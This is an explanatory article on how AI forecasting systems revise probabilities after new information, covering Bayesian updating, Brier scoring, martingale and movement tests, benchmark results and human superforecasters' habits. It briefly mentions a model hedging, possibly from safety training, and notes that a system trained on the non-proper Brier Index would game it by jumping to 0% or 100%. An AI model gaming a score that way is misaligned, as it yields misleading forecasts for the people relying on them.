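# Anchoring and over-updating in AI forecasting systems given new information

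## The task: revising a forecast when information arrives

An AI forecasting system is a program that gives probabilities for future events. Given a yes-or-no question such as "Will X happen by 30 June?", it returns a probability, such as 20%. The system is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to write and to follow instructions. People have answered such questions for years on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and in prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The crowd forecast is the forecasters' combined probability or the market's price, and AI systems are usually compared with it.

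New information can arrive between the day a question opens and its deadline. For example, negotiators may walk out, a statistics office may publish a figure, the user may mention their own estimate, or the market price may jump. The system may then change its forecast, and that change is called an update. Over-updating means changing the forecast more than the information warrants, and under-updating means changing it less. Anchoring is a related fault in which the forecast stays too close to a number the system has already seen, whether its own earlier forecast or somebody else's figure.

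### From question to probability

The usual sequence of steps comes from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first automated system to come near the accuracy of a human crowd. One of the paper's sample questions asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. The question opened on 17 April, the day a frozen valve stopped a launch attempt, and resolved yes three days later.

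Retrieval starts with a language model writing search queries for each question. Halawi and colleagues prompted the model in two ways, because queries taken directly from the question missed too much. For an election, the first prompt produces searches for polls. The second breaks the question into sub-questions, which adds searches for campaign finances and economic indicators. News services return articles for all these queries. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, drops the low scorers and summarises the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries then go into the forecasting model's input.

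The forecasting model next follows a fixed set of instructions. It restates the question, lists arguments for and against, weighs them and gives an initial probability. Then it checks that figure for over- or underconfidence, considers the base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened) and changes the figure if needed. The system collects six forecasts this way, three from OpenAI's GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 with further training on forecasting. The system's answer is the trimmed mean of the six, an average that discounts extreme values.

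This design was still in use in 2026. One of that year's strongest systems, built by Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, runs several models, and has another model combine their reasoning, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Retrieval ranks articles by relevance, so several of the 15 summaries may repeat one news agency's report, and nothing in the ranking marks them as copies. Halawi and colleagues ran their system on up to five dates per question, and on each date the model's input included the question and the articles but no earlier forecast. The "update" between two dates is therefore the difference between two separate runs, and part of it is chance. A system that is given its last forecast varies less by chance, but it can anchor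 on that forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a forecast *f* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is (*f* − *o*)², averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

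On 914 test questions, Halawi and colleagues' full system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). Removing the specially trained model worsened the score to 0.186, and removing the news as well worsened it to 0.206. Most of the system's gain over a bare language model therefore came from reading articles, so withholding news to prevent bad updates would make its forecasts less accurate.

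A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about three in ten of the events it puts at 30% occur. A forecaster that always gives the base rate and ignores all news can be perfectly calibrated. Good calibration therefore does not show that a system revises its forecasts well, and tests of updating have to examine the revisions themselves.

### How far a forecast should move

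Bayes' rule gives the size of a correct update. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds come from the prior, the forecaster's probability before the information arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the information if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not happen.

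Suppose the question is whether two governments will sign a treaty by 30 June, and the prior is 20%. A newspaper then reports that the negotiators have extended their talks. If such reports appear in 60% of the cases that end in a signature and 20% of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%. Of 100 such negotiations, 20 would succeed, 12 of them with a report, and 80 would fail, 16 of them with a report. The treaty is therefore signed in 12 of the 28 cases with a report, which is also about 43%.

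A forecaster can revise a forecast in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Updating adds the log of the likelihood ratio to the log of the odds, so a forecaster can add half of that amount or add it twice. Using half the evidence means multiplying the odds by the square root of 3, which gives 30%. Double counting means multiplying them by 9, which gives 69%. If 43% is the true probability, the expected Brier scores are as follows.

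| Treatment of the report | New forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% | 0.297 |
| Uses half of it | 30% | 0.261 |
| Uses all of it | 43% | 0.245 |
| Counts it twice | 69% | 0.314 |

In this example, the forecaster who counts the report twice does worse than the one who never read it. That ranking depends on the numbers chosen, but double counting is an easy mistake for a model that reads 15 summaries at a time. Once the first article is known, a second that repeats it has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because it would have appeared whether or not the event was going to happen. A model that treats the second article as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again.

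The likelihood ratio is seldom known in practice. No table records how often negotiators extend their talks before signing an agreement, and two careful people might estimate the ratio at 2 and at 5. Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgement of the evidence when they use Bayes' rule to revise a forecast.

### Two senses of anchoring

Writers on judgement use "anchoring" for two opposite faults. The first is staying too close to one's own initial forecast, which is a form of under-updating. A forecaster who said 20% last week reads the report on the treaty talks and moves only to 25%, because 20% still feels natural. The second is moving towards a number that carries little information, which is over-updating. A user says, without evidence, that the chance must be 70%, and the forecast rises from 20% to 40%. The user's remark has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the forecast should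 not have changed.

The same system can easily over-update on one piece of information and under-update on another. Suppose it starts at 20% and moves to 40% after the user suggests 70% with no basis. The report on the talks then arrives, with a likelihood ratio of 3. This should raise the forecast from 40% to 67%, but the system anchors on 40% and moves only to 45%. Its final answer is two points from the 43% that Bayes' rule gives when the user's remark is ignored and the report is used in full, so a test that scores only final answers would miss both errors. Whether a system updates too much therefore depends on which piece of information is meant.

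Under-updating can also occur without an anchor. Halawi and colleagues found that their system did better than the crowd soon after a question opened and worse as resolution approached. It seldom gave very low probabilities. On questions where the crowd was within five points of certainty, the system's forecast was on the correct side of 50% more often than on other questions, but its Brier score was worse relative to the crowd's. They describe this as hedging even as the evidence becomes more decisive, and suspect that safety training taught the model to be noncommittal. The system never saw its own earlier forecasts, so it cannot have anchored on them. Alternatively, the search may have missed the decisive article, in which case retrieval failed and the forecasts were reasonable given what the model had read.

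### News, a user's number and the crowd

The strength of an article as evidence about an event depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the article would be if the event were coming than if it were not. The ratio accounts for the chance that the reporter made a mistake or that someone planted the story, and dramatic wording does not increase it.

When a user offers a probability without a reason, a forecasting system cannot tell from the number alone how far to update. "I'd say 70%" may come from an official who was in the negotiating room, or from someone who made it up to see what the system would do. The right update could be anything from no change to moving nearly all the way to 70%. The system can ask for the reason behind the number and weigh it like any other evidence.

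The crowd forecast also gives a conclusion without the reasons for it, but many people contribute to it and revise it as they read the news, so it already reflects much of what a search engine finds. If the system reads the report on the talks, moves from 20% to 43%, and then sees a market at 43% whose traders have read the same report, it should stay at 43%. Starting from the market price and then adjusting for last week's headlines would also count the same news twice. However, the crowd forecast does not capture all the useful information. When Halawi and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight, the score improved from 0.149 to 0.146. Market prices also become less accurate as they age. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that on 3,175 questions, ten-day-old prices scored 0.0843 and current ones 0.0767.

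### How good the systems are at the end of 2026

The main public comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from statistical series such as inflation rates or riot counts. The rest are market questions, taken from prediction platforms. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

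*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led clearly in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from that of Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16).

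The leaderboard now shows a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The index is easier to read than the Brier score but is a bad target for training. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that the index, unlike the Brier score, is not strictly proper. On a single question, it depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, and a system rewarded for minimizing that distance would do best by over-updating to 0% or 100%.

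On ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that an entrant would score 70.93 by simply submitting the market price given in its prompt. Three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries did no better than that. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, so departing from the price made their forecasts worse on the whole. Dominus also compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is a harder standard to beat. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. Matching the superforecasters therefore does not mean beating the market, and most systems have done neither.

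The superforecasters in the comparison gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, on questions that the 2026 systems never faced, so comparing the two groups depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares continuously improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. ForecastBench also takes only one forecast per market question from each entrant, so it measures how good a forecast is on a given day but not how the system would revise it a week later.

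Live contests avoid the problem of the frozen baseline, and their results support the same conclusion. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the margin had been 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup in August.

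These results come mostly from specialised systems with their own retrieval and aggregation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. The choice of system also matters a great deal. In Wilson's tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals.

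## Measuring whether a forecaster updates too much or too little

To judge how well a system revises its forecasts, researchers need at least two forecasts on the same question and a standard for how much the forecast should have changed. The likelihood ratio of real news is rarely known, so they rely on substitutes for it.

| Test | Standard of comparison | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | The exact Bayesian answer | A game or simulation with known probabilities |
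| Martingale regression | No predictable next change | Repeated forecasts on many questions |
| Movement against uncertainty | Movement equal to the uncertainty resolved | Repeated forecasts, preferably followed to resolution |
| Crowd comparison | The crowd's change over the same period | A history of crowd forecasts or prices |
| Rescaling | Outcomes | Many resolved questions |

### Artificial tasks with an exact answer

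In a card game or a simulation, the experimenter knows the probabilities and can calculate the correct update with Bayes' rule. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain used two-player poker to test Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B. They compared 1,084 of the model's beliefs with two calculated answers. The first is based only on the card combinations the opponent could hold. The second is also based on the opponent's actions, since players tend to bet differently with strong hands than with weak ones. The difference between the two answers is the update that the opponent's actions justify.

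Llama's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The model gave "trash" hands, the weakest kind, a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that it updated by roughly the same amount however strong the evidence was. Dividing every update by four would therefore make the updates about the right size, but they would still have almost no relation to the evidence.

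*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a correlation to compare models' updates with Bayesian updates in several games, and found that the agreement declined as the games went on. A correlation stays the same if every update doubles, so it cannot show whether the models updated too much. A test should therefore report the size of the updates separately from their correlation with Bayesian updates.

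Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this pattern could update by exactly the right amount on average. The problem is easy to detect in an artificial task, because the experimenter can group the updates by the strength of the evidence.

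Artificial tasks leave out most of what makes forecasting hard. A poker player does not have to decide whether a newspaper report is reliable or whether two articles share a source, so a model could pass the poker test and still count the same news twice.

### Whether the current forecast predicts the next change

In the earlier treaty example, the prior was 20% and a report of extended talks raised it to 43%. With the same numbers, the absence of a report lowers it to 11%. The report appears in 28% of cases, so beforehand the forecaster has a 28% chance of a 23-point rise and a 72% chance of a 9-point fall, and the expected change is zero.

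This is the martingale property: a sound forecaster's expected next update, given what it knows now, is zero. If it expected its forecast to rise on average, it should have raised the forecast already. It follows that nothing the forecaster knew at the time should predict the direction and size of the next change on average. A tester can check this by fitting a straight line to many pairs of forecasts:

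change in forecast = *M* × current forecast + constant + error

For a sound forecaster, the slope *M* is zero. A negative slope means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when earlier updates were too large and later evidence corrects them. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, as happens when updates are too small and forecasts have to keep moving in the same direction as evidence accumulates. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, recommend adding several earlier forecasts to the regression, all of which should have slopes of zero.

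*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the simple version to language models and named the slope the Martingale Score. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, reasoned about questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the view expressed at each step. The researchers ran each of the six models under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, and a prompt to favour its initial view.

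When the models reasoned alone, all 18 combinations of model and prompt had positive scores on the forecasting questions, averaging +0.037, and 15 differed significantly from zero. At the average score, a forecast of 80% gains about two points relative to a forecast of 20% at every reasoning step, and the gains can add up over a long chain of reasoning. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. It was stronger on contested questions of value, where the average was +0.103. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but the estimates varied widely, from −0.093 to +0.056, so they do not show that debate removes the problem.

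Setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. He et al. interpret this as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy, though a correlation between setups doesn't rule out that weaker reasoning causes both. The experiment supplied no new outside evidence during the reasoning, so the positive scores show that these models, which are now one or two generations old, became more convinced of their first opinion as they reasoned. The experiment did not test how they would respond to new information such as a news article.

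Other researchers have tested the martingale property on a model's own output. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 extend simple artificial datasets, and found that the predictions sometimes drifted without any new real data. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A forecasting system that rereads its own earlier reasoning could drift in the same way, and a tester who saw only the forecasts might mistake the drift for a response to news.

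### Movement compared with uncertainty

Large swings are reasonable if they bring a forecaster closer to knowing the answer. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this idea into a test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% and zero once the outcome is certain. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

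The proof takes one line of algebra. For a revision from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster already knows *p*, and the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero by the martingale property. The right-hand side therefore has an expected value of zero for every revision, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Uncertainty falls to zero when a question resolves, so the expected total movement from the first forecast to resolution equals the initial uncertainty.

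Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives a signal that justifies moving to either 80% or 20%. Moving to 80% adds 0.3² = 0.09 of movement. The event then happens in four cases out of five, which adds 0.2² = 0.04, and does not happen in the fifth, which adds 0.8² = 0.64. This last step adds 0.16 on average, so the expected total is 0.25, equal to the uncertainty at the start. The table compares this forecaster with three others who receive the same signal.

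| Forecast after the signal | Movement at the signal | Expected movement at resolution | Total | Total ÷ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (correct) | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 95% or 5% (too far) | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.385 | 1.54 |
| 60% or 40% (not far enough) | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.84 |
| 50% (ignores the signal) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |

The squared change at resolution is also the Brier score of the last forecast. The forecaster who reports 95% or 5% has excess movement because it makes a large revision and then has a worse Brier score than the forecaster who reports 80% or 20%.

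Following questions to resolution matters in this example because the term (2*p* − 1) is zero at 50%, so a single revision that starts there passes the test whatever its size. The jump from 50% to 95% produces 0.203 of movement and reduces the stated uncertainty by the same 0.203, so the error can be detected only once the questions resolve.

The ratio in the last column allows comparisons between datasets. Augenblick and Rabin obtained 1.20 for 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and 1.05 for prices in a sports-betting market. A ratio above 1 can have different causes. In one of their simulations, a forecaster that over-reacted to news, raising the likelihood ratio of every signal to the power 1.15, had a ratio of 1.16. Another weighed new signals correctly but gave earlier evidence less and less weight. It raised its prior odds to the power 0.95 at each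 step, which pulled its prior slightly towards 50%, and had a ratio of 1.14. The first forecaster ends up too certain and the second not certain enough, so a calibration check can help to tell them apart.

The test also needs enough data, and Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across the dataset is at least 3. A question that starts at 20% contributes 0.16 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 19 such questions, or about 63 if they start at 5%. These are minimums for the statistics to work at all. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who overweighted each signal by a fifth, the test detected the fault 23% of the time with 30 questions and 62% of the time with 100. A check for whether one change predicts the next detected it only 14% of the time with 100 questions.

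A single question is occasionally enough to show that a forecaster updates too much. A sound forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, which would take about 52 swings of 20 points each. Detecting too little movement takes more than one question, because sound forecasters also often barely change their forecasts before an expected outcome.

### Passing without being accurate

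The forecaster that ignores the signal has a ratio of exactly 1.00, the same as the forecaster that uses it correctly. Its regression slope is also zero, because it never changes its forecast before the outcome and is right half the time. But its Brier score is 0.25, against 0.16 for the correct forecaster. The martingale and movement tests check whether a series of forecasts is consistent with sound use of some body of evidence, not whether the forecaster found the evidence that mattered. A system whose search returns nothing useful can pass both tests by repeating the base rate.

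For the same reason, how far the ratio falls below 1 is a poor guide to how big the forecaster's mistake is. In the example above, a forecaster who moves to 65% or 35% has a ratio of 0.82. One who moves only to 55% or 45% makes a bigger mistake but has a ratio of 0.90, which is closer to 1.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In one of their datasets, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced overall, although the forecasts over-reacted early and under-reacted later. So a tester should repeat the calculation separately for early and late revisions, and for different kinds of input.

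Conversely, a calibrated forecaster can fail the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin describe one that remembers only the latest signal. Its probabilities match the frequency of events on any given day, but it swings back and forth without ever becoming more certain. An AI system that starts fresh each day and reads mainly the latest headlines could behave the same way.

### Random variation between runs

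A language model can give different answers to the same input. If each forecast contains an independent random error with standard deviation *s*, each revision includes the errors from both the old and new forecasts. Together they add about 2*s*² of movement, even if nothing has happened in the world.

For a question that starts at 20% and goes through 20 revisions, a random error of five points in each forecast adds 20 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.10 of movement. The initial uncertainty is only 0.16, so a sound forecaster would have a ratio of about 1.6 and appear to over-update badly. Averaging four runs for each forecast divides *s*² by four and lowers the ratio to about 1.16. Revising more often makes the problem worse, because each revision adds another 2*s*².

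Random error distorts the regression in the same direction. A forecast that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time, which makes the slope negative. With five points of random error and a standard deviation of 25 points in forecasts across questions, a sound forecaster would have a slope of about −0.04. The average effect He and colleagues found was the same size but positive. Independent errors by their judge model would therefore have made entrenchment look smaller, so they cannot explain the positive scores.

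Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected both measures for noise in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They estimated the regression slope using the forecast before the current one, because its random error does not appear in the next change. For movement, they estimated the noise from how much consecutive changes tended to reverse each other, then subtracted it. They tested the method on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly but reported its beliefs with added noise. The agent had a slope of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024 per step before correction, and neither figure could be distinguished from zero afterward.

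They then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing chemistry and biology experiments. All five over-reacted to new laboratory results even after the correction, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of data as after later ones. He and colleagues had used the same kind of regression and found entrenchment in models reasoning without new data, so the two findings are compatible. Neither experiment gave a model news about a future event.

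The correction for movement can subtract real over-reaction along with random error. If a system over-reacts to a headline on Monday and corrects itself on Tuesday, the two changes reverse each other just as random errors do, so the correction removes part of the over-reaction from the measurement. A developer can avoid this by running the system several times on identical input and measuring *s* directly. Both corrections also assume that errors on different dates are independent, which is false if the system reads its previous forecast, since it may carry a chance error forward.

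Whether random variation counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Augenblick and Rabin point out that genuine random changes of mind also depart from sound updating, and a user who sees a forecast jump from 20% to 28% overnight will not care why. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because averaging several runs reduces random variation, while instructing the model to be more cautious about news could make it under-update.

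### Questions with a deadline

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a given date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a minister will resign within ten weeks, with the same risk every week. There is a 97.8% chance that the minister will still be in office after one week, and the forecast should then fall to 18.2% because less time is left. If the minister resigns in that week, which has a 2.2% chance, the forecast jumps to 100%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20%.

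When the chance of a resignation before a deadline starts at 20%, a sound forecaster will make only downward revisions on about four out of five such questions. This is consistent with the martingale property, which requires the average change to be zero, because rare large rises offset the frequent small falls. Counting upward and downward revisions is therefore not a valid test for slow updating, even though an observer could win most bets on the direction of the next change. A system that stays at 20% until the final week is making a mistake, because each week without a resignation is evidence against one occurring before the deadline.

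Testers can create a false violation by leaving out the jumps. This happens easily if they analyse only the questions still open at the end of the study, or if the platform stops recording forecasts once an event occurs. In the example, the remaining data would show an average fall of 1.8 points in the first week. A question that starts at 50% would fall by 3.6 points. Since higher forecasts fall further, the regression would give a slope of about −0.06, which would look like over-updating where there is none.

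Including the outcomes does not help if the dataset is too small to contain any jumps. Augenblick and Rabin show that a long series of tiny, uniform changes can make a standard significance test strongly reject a sound forecaster. They set a minimum of 3 for total movement to prevent this, because small changes add very little to it when squared.

### Comparison with the crowd

If a question also appears on a prediction market or forecasting platform, a tester can compare the system's change with the crowd's over the same period. EvolveCast, a benchmark of how language models revise forecasts after news, uses this method. Log odds are a sensible scale for the comparison. If the crowd goes from 20% to 43% after the report on the treaty talks and the system goes from 20% to 30%, the system's change in log odds is about half the crowd's. The tester can calculate this the same day, without waiting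 for the treaty to be signed or abandoned.

The method treats the crowd's change as correct, so any error the crowd makes distorts the result. If the crowd overreacts to a dramatic headline, a system that responds sensibly will appear to under-update, while one that overreacts equally will score perfectly. If few people trade in a market, its price may take days to respond to news, and a system that updates at once will appear to over-update. Trading also causes small random price changes, and Augenblick and Rabin had to remove the rapid ones before the betting prices they studied came close to passing the movement test.

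Comparing changes can also mislead when the system and the crowd start from different forecasts. Suppose the system had already inferred from other sources that the talks were going well and was at 40%, while the crowd was still at 20%. When the report appears, both go to 43%. The system moves only 3 points and the crowd moves 23, but the system has made no error. A tester should therefore compare the forecasts before and after the news as well as the changes. The tester should also make sure that the system could not look up the crowd's number.

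### Rescaling past updates

The most direct test is whether the forecasts would have been more accurate if every update had been smaller or larger. For each resolved question, the tester takes the forecast before an update and the forecast after it, and multiplies the change in log odds by a factor *k*:

rescaled log odds = old log odds + *k* × (new log odds − old log odds)

A factor *k* of 1 leaves the forecasts unchanged, 0 cancels the updates, and 2 doubles them. The tester tries a range of factors, scores the rescaled forecasts against the outcomes, and finds the factor with the best Brier score. A best factor below 1 indicates over-updating, and one above 1 indicates under-updating. In the earlier example, the best factor is 0.47 for the forecaster who reports 95% or 5%, and 3.4 for the one who reports 60% or 40%. Each factor changes that forecaster's reports to 80% or 20%. Researchers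 have also used rescaling to study human forecasters in tournaments.

This test compares forecasts with outcomes, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's judgement, but it needs many resolved questions because each outcome is only a yes or a no. For example, reporting 95% when the evidence justifies 80% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225. But on a single question, the more extreme forecast scores slightly better 80% of the time and much worse the other 20%, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.12. It therefore takes about 114 independent questions before the expected average difference is twice its standard error. For a forecaster who reports 85% instead of 80%, it takes about 1,000. Questions about the same election have related outcomes, so ten of them provide much less information than ten independent questions.

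Developers cannot always use old questions to get a large enough sample, because a model may have learned the outcomes in training. He et al. used only events that resolved after their models' training data ended, and a test of rescaling needs the same restriction.

Rerun noise also affects this test by pushing the best *k* below 1, even for a system that weighs evidence correctly. Shrinking the update towards the earlier forecast removes some of the random error in the later one, which improves the score. Averaging forecasts over several runs reduces this effect.

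If the best factor is clearly different from 1, the developer can apply it to future forecasts. Foster and Stine propose a related adjustment for forecasts that move too much, a filter that smooths the series of forecasts and lowers the expected squared error without changing the model. They demonstrated it on forecasts of which team would win a basketball game. However, a single factor for all updates is a crude correction for a language model. If the model updates too much on headlines and too little on official statistics, the same *k* will improve one kind of forecast and harm the other.

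### A measuring procedure

The tests work best together because the early ones need no outcomes and the later ones can check their results. A practical order for a system that forecasts real events is as follows.

1. Choose the questions and the revision dates in advance. Save every forecast with the articles and other inputs behind it, and keep questions that resolve early in the dataset.
2. Measure the random variation. Run the system at least five times on identical saved inputs, for questions across the whole range of probabilities, and calculate *s*² separately for forecasts near 50% and near the extremes. Then repeat the runs with a fresh search each time to see how much retrieval adds.
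3. Test individual inputs. Compare forecasts with and without a particular article, user estimate or crowd forecast, keeping everything else the same, and use the average of several runs for each.
4. Compare the changes with the crowd's where a busy market exists. Read the articles behind the largest disagreements before deciding who was wrong.
5. Add the outcomes as questions resolve, and calculate the ratio of movement to uncertainty after subtracting 2*s*² per revision. Wait until total movement reaches 3, and treat all revisions of one question as a single group when estimating the margin of error.
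6. Run the martingale regression with the correction for noise. Repeat it for different kinds of input and different times to the deadline.
7. Put simulated forecasts from an exact Bayesian forecaster, with the same amount of random error and the same deadlines, through steps 5 and 6. If the simulated forecaster fails, the fault lies in the analysis.
8. Once a few hundred independent questions have resolved, find the best rescaling factor on half of them and apply it to the other half. Adopt it only if the Brier score improves on the questions that played no part in choosing it.

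## What skilled human forecasters do

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and recorded every revision to their forecasts. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues used more than 400,000 of these forecasts to study how accurate forecasters revise their predictions. The data cover 481 questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the 2013 German election. Half stayed open for 81 days or longer.

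The core sample consists of 515 people who revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They worked alone, could not see anyone else's forecasts, and could revise whenever they liked. Each forecast counted towards the forecaster's score every day until they replaced it, so missing important news kept hurting their score.

### Frequency, size and confirmation

Atanasov and colleagues measured three habits. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes per question, including the first but excluding repeats. Size is the average distance between one forecast and the next, also excluding repeats. Confirmation is the share of all forecasts in which the person re-enters the same number. If someone forecasts 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and ends at 9%, the frequency is 3, the average update is 28 percentage points, and one forecast in four is a confirmation. Forecasters in the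 sample averaged 2.0 forecasts per question and 20 points per update.

Questions with surprising outcomes tend to force large updates and worsen people's scores. Measuring updating habits and accuracy on the same questions would therefore have linked large updates to bad scores even if skill played no part. To avoid this, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. They also scored each forecaster relative to others on the same question, because people chose which questions to answer.

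Forecasters' updating habits were very stable. A person's update size on one half of the questions correlated at 0.79 with their update size on the other half, and the correlation for update frequency was 0.98. Accuracy was slightly less stable, at 0.75.

All three habits predicted accuracy. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 2. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, its regression predicts a score of 0.18 for an untrained forecaster with average habits. The table shows how that prediction changes when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the other two stay the same.

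| Habit | Low value | Predicted Brier score | High value | Predicted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.195 | 2.8 | 0.165 |
| Average update size | 10 points | 0.165 | 31 points | 0.195 |
| Share of confirmations | 1% | 0.175 | 37% | 0.185 |

Update size predicted forecasters' accuracy better than intelligence tests or political knowledge did. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.146, against 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Better calibration accounts for about 15% of that gap. The rest comes from better discrimination, which is giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not.

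The 175 superforecasters in the data updated even more often and in smaller steps, making 5.1 forecasts per question and moving 11 points at a time. They had also received training and worked in teams of 12 to 15, so talent alone may not explain the difference. Among them, small updates predicted accuracy about as strongly as in the core sample, but the link between frequent updates and accuracy was a third weaker and no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that a second revision probably brings in more missed news than a sixth.

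According to research cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), superforecasters are also more likely to use single percentage points, while typical forecasters favour multiples of 10%. Using single points allows smaller updates, because a forecaster who uses only multiples of 10% cannot change a forecast by less than 10 percentage points.

The link between small updates and accuracy is less certain for questions that end in a surprise. On 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, as when a leader who might have left office stayed past the deadline. On the remaining questions, the link was only a third as strong and did not differ significantly from zero, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them. Atanasov and colleagues argue that their results would hold if more questions ended in change, but this estimate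 gives that claim little support. They accept that the pattern may not carry over to sports or drug trials, where one event can justify a large update.

### Why smaller updates are not a recipe

Forecasters who made smaller updates were more accurate mainly on their first forecasts. Those whose updates were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 more accurate. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but those who updated more often had much more accurate last forecasts.

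This makes sense if forecasters have a fair idea of how good their own forecasts are. If the evidence supports 25%, a forecaster who starts there has little to correct later, but one who starts at 70% needs a large correction. Advising that forecaster to make smaller updates would only keep the forecast wrong for longer.

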